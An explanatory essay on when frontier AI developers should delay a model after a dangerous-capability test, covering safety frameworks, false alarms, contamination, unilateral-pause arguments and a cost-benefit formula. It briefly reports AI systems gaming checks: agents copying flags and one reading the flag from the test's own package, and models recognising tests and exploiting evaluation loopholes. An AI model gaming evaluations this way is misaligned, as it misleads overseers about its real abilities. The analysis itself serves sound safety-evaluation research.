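# The competitive cost of delaying an AI model after a capability test

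## How can a capability test delay a model by mistake?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models for dangerous abilities before release, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. If a model scores high, the company may hold it back for weeks or months to build protections, while rivals can keep releasing theirs. The delay may prevent serious harm if the model is dangerous, but if it isn't, the company loses time and customers for little or no gain in safety, and some of those customers may go to a less careful company. Some people who work on AI safety think one cautious developer acting alone can leave the world worse off, while others think this argument is mostly an excuse for weak protections.

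### From test result to decision

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. Testers try to get as much out of the model as they can, because they want to know what a determined attacker could do with it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), they use a version that almost never refuses a request, run it at its highest settings and give it the best supporting software available. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model.

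OpenAI's document is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which protections each test finding requires. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most of these policies began as voluntary promises, but laws have begun to address them. OpenAI (2026) has described how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

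A framework centers on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. Safeguards lower the risk from a model and include training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering what goes in and out, monitoring use, limiting access, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft. OpenAI has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools of 2021 did. It is Critical if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Models at either level need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.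 Google DeepMind (2025) uses similar "critical capability levels" and runs early-warning evaluations to catch models approaching them.

Developers can't measure these thresholds directly, because it would be unethical to let novices build weapons to see whether a model helps them, so they measure stand-ins. OpenAI runs automated tests and sets an "indicative threshold" for each in advance, a result that suggests the model may have crossed the real threshold. If the evidence is unclear, staff can order a "deep dive", which may include expert attempts to misuse the model, outside evaluations or laboratory studies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, then reviews the evidence, makes what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment" and gives a recommendation. The company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

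A developer that judges a model to be over a threshold, or too close to it, can respond in several ways:

- pause training, so that the model does not become more capable before the protections exist;
- postpone the release;
- restrict access, giving the model or its riskiest abilities only to selected users;
- release the model to everyone with heavier filters.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company used all four with its Astra model in the summer of 2026. The last two need not delay the launch if the safeguards are ready by then. A mistaken finding causes a long delay mainly when the developer still has to build the safeguards.

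### False alarms and misses

The model is either over the threshold or below it, and the developer finds one or the other. That makes four cases.

| | Finding: over the threshold, or possibly over | Finding: below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is over** | Correct alarm: the safeguards meet a real danger | Miss: a dangerous model goes out without the safeguards it needs |
| **Model is below** | False alarm: the safeguards or the delay answer a danger that is not there | Correct clearance: the model ships as planned |

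A false alarm is a finding that a model has crossed, or may have crossed, a threshold when it has not. A miss is a finding that a model is below a threshold when it has crossed it. A developer needs better tests to reduce both errors, because with any given set of tests, lowering the score that triggers concern means missing fewer dangerous models but holding back more harmless ones.

Capability tests can miss dangerous abilities as well as raise false alarms. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A developer that trusted its tests less after every false alarm would also have to account for this risk.

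### How a harmless model ends up over the line

One cause is leaked test material. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, and if that text includes the answers to a test, a model can recall them and look more capable than it is. Cybersecurity tests are vulnerable because many reuse "capture-the-flag" puzzles from hacking contests, in which contestants break into a program to find a hidden string, the flag, and then publish their solutions. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) compared AI agents on reused puzzles and on puzzles from live contests, whose solutions had not yet been published. The agents solved 14.4% of the reused puzzles and 6.3% of the live ones. Leakage may explain part of the gap, but the live puzzles may also have been harder. The models tested were already old by 2026. The team also gave one agent a web search tool, and it often copied answers outright.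 In one case it installed the test's own software package and read the flag from it.

Developers can address contamination by running a fresh test. When Astra scored 100% on a public test of attack-writing, OpenAI suspected contamination and built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did far better than its predecessor.

A test can also be easier than the task it stands for, and the clearest example comes from biology. On specialised questions about laboratory troubleshooting, the leading model scored 43.8%, against 22.1% for virologists answering in their own fields, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). That score does not show that the model could turn an amateur into a competent virologist. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in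 a real laboratory to work through tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had the internet alone, and half also had the leading models of the time. In the AI group 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% in the internet group, a difference well within chance.

On computer-based tasks, by contrast, access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). A developer relying on that kind of test alone would have had good reason to raise an alarm, but the laboratory trial suggests the alarm would have overstated what novices could do in a laboratory in mid-2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, so the gap between knowing what to do and being able to do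 it may have narrowed since.

The same weakness appears in hacking tests with much newer models. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the step-by-step records of six models on 240 puzzles. Depending on the test, only 62% to 87% of the flags the models found came with evidence of an actual attack. Counting only those flags lowered every model's score by 17% to 23%. Of the 127 flags that first appeared in a model's own reasoning, human reviewers traced only nine to memory.

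A fuller comparison may not support an early sign of danger from the same study. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study led from Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had non-experts write attack plans with and without a model. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which were which. Some model-assisted plans in all four domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) received expert-level ratings for their instructions, but the comparison with the control group confirmed a material gain only in the radiological domain. A developer that relied on the instruction ratings alone would have raised alarms in the other three domains that the comparison did not support.

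The remaining cause is the precautionary designation, which can delay a model even when the test isn't faulty. Some developers treat a model as over a threshold when they cannot rule out that it has crossed it. Anthropic applies stronger protections when a model reaches a threshold, and also when the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. It made a precautionary designation for Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under its "ASL-3" standard, a stricter package of filters, monitoring and security. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed the standard, but the model's results were clearly better than its predecessor's, and the company could not exclude the need. Several companies made similar choices in 2025 after tests could not rule out that their models could help novices with biological weapons.

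False alarms can result from a developer's policy rather than from measurement error. Suppose a developer tests ten models and correctly judges that each has a 30% chance of being over the threshold. If the developer treats "cannot rule out" as a crossing, all ten get the stronger safeguards, and on average seven of those findings are false alarms, even though the tests made no errors. If it instead treats a model as safe until someone proves it dangerous, the same ten results produce three misses on average. The two rules differ in who carries the burden of proof. Better tests would leave fewer uncertain cases, but the developer would still have to choose which rule to apply to those that remain.

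Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma": acting early can lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for firm data can leave people exposed. OpenAI has moved further towards making the developer prove safety. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. Such a rule will produce more false alarms than one that lets training continue unless there is proof of danger, but its defenders accept this in order to miss fewer real dangers.

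### Why a false alarm is hard to recognise afterwards

Once the safeguards are on, the developer loses the easiest way to find out whether it needed them. If nobody uses the model to attack anyone for a year, the model may have been harmless all along, or it may have been dangerous and the safeguards worked.

A developer learns little about whether a model is dangerous from a year without an attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous model released without extra safeguards would have a 2% chance of leading to an attack each year, and that the safeguards stop nine attacks in ten. With the safeguards in place, the chance of a year without an attack is 99.8% if the model is dangerous and 100% if it is not. A developer that initially put the chance of danger at 50% would lower it only to 49.95% after such a year. Neither critics who call the test a false alarm nor supporters who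 call the safeguards a success could cite the year as proof.

False alarms are harder to settle than true ones, because one convincing demonstration is enough to confirm a true alarm. OpenAI took under four weeks to go from being unable to rule out that Astra met the Critical cyber threshold to confirming that it did. Confirming a false alarm requires showing that a model cannot do something, even with its safeguards off and users trying hard.

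The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues comes close to such a check on Claude Opus 4. Its participants had models from the Opus 4 series with the safety filters off, but the trial cannot clear the model. Participants could switch freely between products from three companies, so the result can't be attributed to any one of them. So few people finished the tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The team's best estimate for a typical task was a 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI makes things worse) to 2.62 (AI helps a lot). The paper also came out in February 2026, six months after the last session, when the developers already had newer models.

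### Who pays for a delay

When a developer delays a model, it loses revenue and users, and it ties up staff and computing power in protections. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that tightening the security of the company's research in the summer of 2026 brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

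Delaying a model can harm society in two ways. First, people go without its benefits while they wait. A hospital's security team that has to wait for a better tool, for example, leaves flaws open for longer. Heavier filters have a similar but smaller effect, since OpenAI concedes that its extra checks can block legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. Second, some users switch to a riskier product instead of waiting.

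The developer's loss can differ greatly from society's. If a customer gives up waiting and subscribes to a rival whose model is just as useful and safe, the developer loses the whole subscription, but society loses almost nothing. If a filter wrongly blocks a researcher who keeps paying, the researcher loses the answer and the developer loses nothing. A company's complaint that a delay was expensive is therefore weak evidence that the delay was bad for the world. Judging that requires knowing where the users went and what they had to do without.

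A false alarm can still be useful if the developer spends the delay building protections. Anthropic said it adopted protections for Claude Opus 4 early partly so that it could develop and refine them before it needed them. A developer can also reuse a filter or security control on its next model, which may actually exceed the threshold.

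## Why might a cautious delay help less careful developers?

The argument that caution can backfire is aimed at the unilateral delay, a postponement by one developer that no rival has agreed to match. It has five premises:

1. When a developer delays a model, some of its users move to rivals.
2. Some of those users do not return when the model finally ships.
3. The rivals who gain them are less careful than the developer that waited.
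4. A developer with a larger share of the market has more influence over safety research, industry norms and government policy.
5. The delay buys little safety, because the alarm was false or because rivals soon ship a model with the same ability.

If all five hold, the careful developer has given up influence to less careful ones and gained almost nothing. Even then, a developer might reasonably give up a little influence for a small reduction in the risk of a very large disaster.

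### What happens if a premise fails

All five premises are empirical, but some are much easier to check than others. Usage data can show whether customers leave during a delay and whether they come back. It is harder to show that market share brings influence over laws and norms, because nobody can rerun the past with different market shares. Comparing how careful two companies are requires judging which precautions matter most. It may never become clear whether an alarm was false.

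If customers wait for the delayed model, they go without it for a while, but no rival gains. If they leave and then return, the rival's gain lasts roughly as long as the delay, which is probably too short for the rival to change a law or an industry standard. If they switch permanently to a rival that is just as careful, the delaying company loses revenue, but the public loses very little. If market share brings no influence over laws or standards, the remaining harm is that some people now use a riskier product. And if the model really was dangerous and no rival could match it soon, the delay prevented some harm, which anyone judging the delay must weigh against the company's lost influence.

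The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, grades AI companies on their safety practices, which provides some outside evidence on whether rivals are less careful. In the summer of 2026 it gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI a C, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Both got a D+ for existential safety. On these grades, the two companies differ only slightly, so the argument that a delay helps less careful developers is stronger if customers leave Anthropic for companies with lower grades than OpenAI's. The grades cover policies, governance and disclosures, so they can't show whose models are safer.

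The evidence on influence is also mixed. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. California, New York and the European Union later drew on these frameworks in their own rules. One developer can clearly influence others. But Anthropic did this by publishing a document, and the episode doesn't show that the company would have had less influence with fewer customers.

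The argument changes somewhat when a developer pauses training instead of postponing a release, because the developer can lose its technical lead even if no customer leaves. The argument then depends less on the premises about users and more on whether a developer needs to be at the frontier to do useful safety research or to have governments listen to it. Most people who make the argument in public mean this version.

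### Who makes the argument

Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that when METR, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluations, first proposed safety frameworks in 2023, it warned that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones went as fast as they could. METR suggested an escape clause that would let a developer keep going if rivals posed unacceptable risks, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea and later joined Anthropic, where he led the 2026 revision of its framework.

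Anthropic gives this worry as its reason for revising its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research. Its previous policy had promised to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever rivals did, although that policy too had an escape clause. The new version, which took effect in February, separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

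Anthropic also writes that this situation "has not yet arisen", though it considers it likely enough to prepare for. It kept that sentence in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026. The company is making a forecast and offers no past case in which a cautious pause backfired.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reported. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also recently suggested that no single company could slow development without regulators. But stopping training is a much bigger step than holding a finished model for six weeks.

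Karnofsky gives the most detailed reasons, which he presents as personal views. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. They would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit staff, while the company that paused would look deluded and over-alarmist. He also thinks the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a joint slowdown, so a developer that drops back loses some of its power to bring one about. He says pausing alone could be the right choice in some future circumstances, but he doubts that anyone can specify them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

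Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related argument in October 2026 in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin's complaints included a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei calls the company's strategy a "race to the top", in which it shows that responsible development is possible and so raises standards for everyone. He says in the reply that the strategy is "hugely more effective" when the company using it is at the frontier (reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

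Most of these advocates work for the company that benefits if they are right, but they have some outside support. Williams and Freund disliked the February policy at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, though they had doubted that it would ever have paused. They agree that the underlying collective action problem is real.

### Can every developer say the same?

If Anthropic can justify releasing a model by saying its rivals are less careful, its rivals can use the same argument. Nate Soares (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, complains that AI company leaders routinely reason this way. He says they acknowledge a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, then claim they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which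 has long warned of this danger.

If five developers each claim to be the most careful, at least four of them are wrong. A defender of the argument can answer that a developer only has to be more careful than the companies its customers would go to. This can be true of several developers at once, although never of the least careful one. Because any developer can make this claim, the claim alone is poor evidence, but it may still be true of some developers.

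Another difficulty is that if every developer acts on the argument, nobody waits, even if they would all prefer that everyone did. Defenders usually accept this and conclude that developers should slow down together or not at all. In June 2026 Anthropic said that AI companies, including itself, should prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their own successors, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. That position is consistent with refusing to stop alone, but developers who use the argument can defend it only to the extent that they work toward an agreement.

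### Who decides which developer is careful?

A company that judges its own carefulness has a large stake in the result. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. A finding that it was no more careful than its rivals would have removed its main public reason for staying in the race. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic as "grading its own homework" because it still sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports.

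Defenders can point to the Future of Life Institute's outside ranking and to decisions that cost money. Amodei's reply to Calvin lists nine such decisions from the previous year, including support for California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular and the use of strict biological filters. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these filters are so strict that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. Mowshowitz, an independent writer on AI, accepts that the choices on the list came at substantial cost, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. Costly choices are better evidence of care than slogans, but they are evidence about the past, and the argument concerns what the developer will do with a more dangerous model.

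Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, does not believe the company is cutting corners now, eWeek reports, but fears that competition could eventually push even a safety-conscious company to accept more risk. If Coxon is right, a developer that keeps racing to preserve its influence may gradually lose the carefulness that made its influence worth having. A less careful company would feel the same pressure and start from a lower standard, but that justifies racing only while the gap between the two companies' standards stays large. The published grades suggest the gap is already small.

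### Is the influence ever used?

Influence is valuable in this argument because a careful developer can use it to make AI safer. Suppose the developer releases a risky model now to keep its influence for a more dangerous moment later. It will have rivals then too, and so the same reason to release. A developer that follows the argument every time may use its influence in other ways, but it will never give any up by delaying a risky model.

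Anthropic's best answer is that it did hold back a model. Constantin reports that the company had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when stronger cybersecurity safeguards were ready. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei says the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. Anthropic held the models back while arguing that pausing alone could make the world less safe, so it evidently does not think every unilateral delay backfires. In April, Anthropic (2026) also clarified its policy to say that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

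Being free to pause is much weaker than promising to pause. Karnofsky has a private document on the circumstances that would call for a unilateral pause. One commenter under his post asked him to publish it, arguing that the time for a unilateral pause will come and may already have passed. Until he publishes it, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic could plausibly reach the point at which it would stop.

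A developer can also use its influence to lobby, which wouldn't require it to fall behind. Williams and Freund argue that if only governments can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should be pressing harder for strong regulation. In early 2026, they thought it was doing less than its own reasoning called for. Amodei cites the California law in the company's defence, but Calvin cites a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Both could accept that the company has influence, even though they disagree about how it uses it.

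### Does "someone else will do it" excuse anyone?

People have used this excuse for many kinds of harmful work, such as selling arms. The philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* is the classic treatment. It also examines a related excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In Glover's example, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred villagers' bowls. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody because no villager would notice the loss of one bean. AI developers could make the same argument, since each new release speeds up the race only a little.

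If a rival would cause the same harm anyway, delaying a model achieves nothing. Anthropic makes a stronger claim, that delay can make matters worse. If that is true, a careful company that waits to avoid causing harm itself does nothing for the people harmed by a careless rival's model. But the stronger claim depends on premises about users, rivals and influence, so a developer can't establish it just by pointing out that a competitor is about to release something similar.

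Rivals also rarely replace a delayed model completely. They may take months to catch up, and defenders can use that time to fix weaknesses. In October 2026, eight months after Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models, the company said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched them at exploiting software flaws. A delay in such a case doesn't stop others from developing the ability, but it can determine whether defenders patch the flaws first.

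Soares does not claim to know whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life on the grounds that others would build it less safely. He holds that anyone who builds it has a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make building it necessary. His view does not rule out a careful developer continuing, but the developer would have to do far more than have better safeguards than its competitors.

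### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, led *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which brought together several of these objections on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale. Its more than 1,000 signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and say the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and reject what they call a reckless attempt to gain power in the name of the greater good.

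The signers challenge the idea that Anthropic deserves the influence it is trying to protect, but they do not compare it with its rivals. The competitive argument depends on that comparison, because a company can be unsafe and still be safer than the one its customers would choose instead. "Quietly" is also an unfair description of the February revision, which Anthropic announced publicly and explained at length.

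The signers also do not share a view on delay. They include Soares and leaders of groups that campaign for a pause in AI development, but also Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who belongs to a movement that wants AI to advance faster. They agree that Anthropic should not trade on a reputation for safety, but many of them would disagree about whether it should hold back a model while others release theirs.

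### What a possible false alarm adds

Anthropic's reasons for not pausing alone would apply even if capability evaluations were perfect and never raised false alarms. Suppose a developer knows that its model is dangerous and that a rival will release an equally dangerous one next month. Waiting alone would prevent little harm and might reduce the developer's influence. This is an argument against almost any unilateral pause.

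A narrower argument applies to delays that follow an uncertain test result. The model may be harmless, in which case delaying it prevents no harm, even if no rival can match it for years. Someone can accept this argument and still reject the broader one. They would want a developer to delay on its own when tests confirm a danger, but not when its staff cannot rule one out.

Uncertainty also makes it less likely that anyone else will stop. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" around its biological threshold. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high. The company says this uncertainty gives it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Karnofsky expects that a developer that paused in this situation would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm,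 which could make people slower to believe a real one later.

Williams and Freund see more value in a pause as a signal, because a company would not accept the competitive loss unless it took the risk seriously. Both views can be right. Such a pause is good evidence that a developer believes in the danger, but much weaker evidence that the danger exists.

The prospect of a pause can also distort testing. Under Anthropic's old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. He takes this as a reason to loosen the link between a finding and a pause. It is equally a reason to let people outside the company decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because they would not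 bear the consequences of a pause.

The narrower argument is limited because no developer knows at the time which of its alarms are false, so delaying less often also means releasing more models whose alarms were real.

A possible false alarm does not have to be expensive either. Anthropic says it put its precautionary ASL-3 safeguards in place on its own and at "reasonable costs", but it expects the higher levels to be much harder. As an example, it cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that the strictest standard for protecting model weights is not currently achievable and will probably require help from national security agencies.

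## When is a delay worth its cost if rivals keep shipping?

A delay is worth its cost when the harm it prevents is greater than the losses it causes. That depends on five quantities:

- *q*, the probability, after the alarm, that the model really is over the capability threshold;
- *H*, the harm from shipping it without stronger safeguards if it is;
- *r*, the replacement share, which is the fraction of the harm a delay would prevent that happens anyway because rivals ship comparable models;
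- *B*, the benefits people go without during the delay;
- *K*, the harm from users moving to riskier rivals.

If the developer ships at once, the expected harm is q × H. If it waits until the safeguards are ready, a share r of that harm happens anyway, and society also bears B and K. Waiting is therefore better when

q × H × (1 − r) > B + K

Every term in the formula is a gain or loss to society, in the same units, so the developer's lost revenue does not count. Rearranging the formula shows that q must exceed (B + K) ÷ (H × (1 − r)) for a delay to be worth its cost. Numbers below without a source are illustrative.

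### How likely is the danger after an alarm?

Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that a model has a 10% chance of being over the threshold. The test flags 90% of models that are over and 20% of models that are below. Among 1,000 such models, 100 are over, and the test flags 90 of them. The other 900 are below, and the test flags 180. Only 90 of the 270 flagged models are over the threshold, so q is one third, even though the test gives the right answer for 81% of all the models.

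The false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of a procedure that draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones. An alarm from that procedure would raise the estimated chance that a model is unsafe from 10% to only 10.5%. Developers routinely build reference models known to have a dangerous ability, and they could use these to measure how often a test detects it, but Kaur finds that almost none report this detection rate. The false-alarm rate is harder to estimate because it requires models known to be acceptable.

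### How high is the bar?

Let H be 100 and B be 10. If there are no rivals, r and K are both zero and the bar is 0.10, so a q of one third is well above it. Competition raises the bar because rivals cause some of the harm anyway and some users move to them.

| Effect of rivals | Expected harm a delay prevents | Cost of the delay | Bar for q | Better choice at q = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0, K = 0 | 33.3 | 10 | 0.10 | Delay |
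| r = 0.5, K = 5 | 16.7 | 15 | 0.30 | Delay, narrowly |
| r = 0.7, K = 5 | 10 | 15 | 0.50 | Ship |

With K at 5, the better choice changes from delaying to shipping when r passes 0.55.

Kaur has published a similar rule without a term for rivals. Under this rule, a developer should release a model only if the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than 1 ÷ L, where L is the net loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. In the example without rivals, releasing an unsafe model causes a loss of 100 but avoids the delay loss of 10, so the net loss is 90 and L is 90 ÷ 10, or 9. At r = 0.7, releasing an unsafe model adds only 30 to the harm and avoids a delay loss of 15, so the net loss is 15 and L is 15 ÷ 15, or 1. The model is just as dangerous, but competition has made releasing it only as bad as an unnecessary delay, instead of nine times as bad.

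Drug regulators have faced the same trade-off for much longer. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what chance of approving an ineffective drug a regulator should accept, given the harm from that error and from rejecting an effective drug. The usual limit is 2.5%. They estimated that the best limit was 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which had no existing therapy, so the usual limit was too strict. For prostate cancer they estimated 1.2% to 1.5%, which made the usual limit too lax. A safety framework that required the same level of proof for every danger could make the same mistake, since H, B and r may be very different for biological weapons and for hacking.

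### How much of the harm would happen anyway?

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that an open model adds very little risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and available elsewhere. This is the argument for a high replacement share (r). But the framework also states that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available, so a developer that claims a high r has often not measured it.

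The replacement share, r, also depends on how long the delay lasts. Suppose the developer will add the safeguards as soon as they are ready, whether or not it has already shipped the model. Shipping early then exposes the public only for the length of the delay. If rivals need 12 weeks to release something comparable and the delay lasts eight, r is zero because no rival catches up before it ends. If the delay lasts 40 weeks, rivals' models are available for 28 of them, and r is 0.7 if the harm would have been spread evenly. Once rivals have caught up, each further week of delay adds to the cost but prevents no further harm. So a developer that expects rivals to catch up in about three months has a good argument against a long delay, but not against a six-week one.

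That calculation treats everyone who might misuse the model alike, but *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) distinguishes well-resourced attackers from casual ones. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group might steal a model's weights, buy access through intermediaries or use a comparable foreign release. Casual attackers mostly depend on what is easy to get. Even a model that anyone can download may be out of their reach. The Chinese developer Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run its Kimi K3. A substitute also has to be capable of the particular harm in question. A rival's model might find software flaws just as well but be unable to carry out an intrusion on its own.

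The overall r is an average across these groups, weighted by each group's share of the harm. Suppose skilled groups would cause 40% of the harm and have an r of 0.9, while casual attackers would cause 60% and have an r of 0.2. The average is 0.48, and in the running example the developer should delay. If the developer considered only the skilled groups, the probability needed to justify a delay would be above 1, and it would conclude that no alarm could justify waiting.

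Commey also shows that a delay can fail against skilled attackers if they find substitutes for the restricted model faster than defenders do, because they then have the ability for longer. In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders about 1.43. The protection that defenders lose belongs in B, so a developer that counts only lost convenience will underestimate what is lost by waiting. Commey adds that this does not necessarily make release the better choice, because casual misuse or irreversible losses can outweigh the lost protection.

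The value of r also isn't fixed, because rivals choose whether to ship. If every developer assumes r = 0.7 and K = 5, they all ship after a single alarm. If they all expect each other to wait, r and K fall to zero, the bar drops to 0.10, and they all delay. The same formula supports either outcome, depending on what developers expect of each other.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that many releases, each adding only a little risk, can lead to a technology that nobody would have accepted in one step. A developer that calculates r separately for each release would miss this accumulated total. The report adds that better defences could keep the added risk low even as models improve.

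### What is a second test worth?

At r = 0.7, a single alarm does not justify a delay, because q is 0.33, below the bar of 0.50. Suppose the developer can run a second test of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first test's. It has a 43% chance of raising another alarm, which would lift q to about 0.69 and justify a delay. If the model passes instead, q would fall to about 0.06, and the developer should ship.

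The developer can compare its options by expected loss. It can leave out the harm that rivals cause anyway, because that harm is the same for every option. This leaves 30 of the original 100 at stake if the model is dangerous.

- Shipping at once has an expected loss of 10, which is one third of 30.
- Delaying at once costs 15.
- Testing again and acting on the result has an expected loss of 7.5. The chance of a second alarm and a delay contributes 6.5, and the chance of shipping a dangerous model that passed contributes 1.

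The retest therefore lowers the expected loss by 2.5 compared with shipping at once, so it is worthwhile if the wait costs less than that, which is a sixth of the cost of the full delay. If the full delay would last 12 weeks and its cost builds up evenly, the retest is worthwhile if it takes less than two weeks. That limit rises to about three and a half weeks if engineers build the safeguards in the meantime, because the wait then counts towards the full delay if the alarm proves right.

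A retest is useful only if its result could change the decision. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews a method doctors use to work this out for tuberculosis. Testing makes sense only when the disease is likely enough that a positive result would justify treatment, but not so likely that treatment would be justified even after a negative one. Even then, a costly or harmful test may not be worthwhile.

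With the bar at 0.50 and the test in the example, a retest can change the decision when the current probability is between 0.18 and 0.89. A q of 0.33 is inside that range, but the original 10% was outside it. A developer that planned to run only one test would have shipped whatever the result, so the first test was useful only because it could lead to a second. If r is above about 0.78, even two alarms are not enough to justify a delay, and the retest has no value for this decision.

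The retest can be a different kind of test from the first. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with cheap tests and moving to realistic ones if the results are worrying or unclear. One example it gives is HonestCyberEval, which shows a model the specific code that contains a flaw. A model that fails even with this help probably couldn't manage a real attack, but success is only a weak sign of danger. A more realistic retest would flag fewer harmless models. If it cut the false-alarm rate from 20% to 5% and still caught 90% of dangerous models, the retest's value in the running example would rise from 2.5 to 4.

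### What if both tests make the same mistake?

The calculation so far assumes that the two tests make unrelated errors, which is often untrue. *Latent Class Analysis* explains that two tests for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, can both react to some other condition the patient has if they are built on a similar principle. Similarly, two written virology tests for AI models might both overstate how much a model would help in a laboratory.

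*A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives formulas for calculating the effect. Suppose the overlap between the errors is halfway between none and the most that the error rates allow. Of the harmless models that set off the original test, 60% also set off the retest, instead of 20%. Of the dangerous models that the original test caught, the retest catches 95%, instead of 90%. A second alarm then raises q only to 0.44, which is below the bar of 0.50. The developer should therefore ship whether the model passes or fails the retest, so the retest has no value. At r = 0.5, where the bar is lower, the retest's value falls by half, from 6.8 to 3.4.

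A repeated test is independent only if it starts again from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Kaur counts an expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each to the previous answer, as having run one trial. Even fresh repetitions may not be independent if the model recognises tests and uses the same strategy in all of them.

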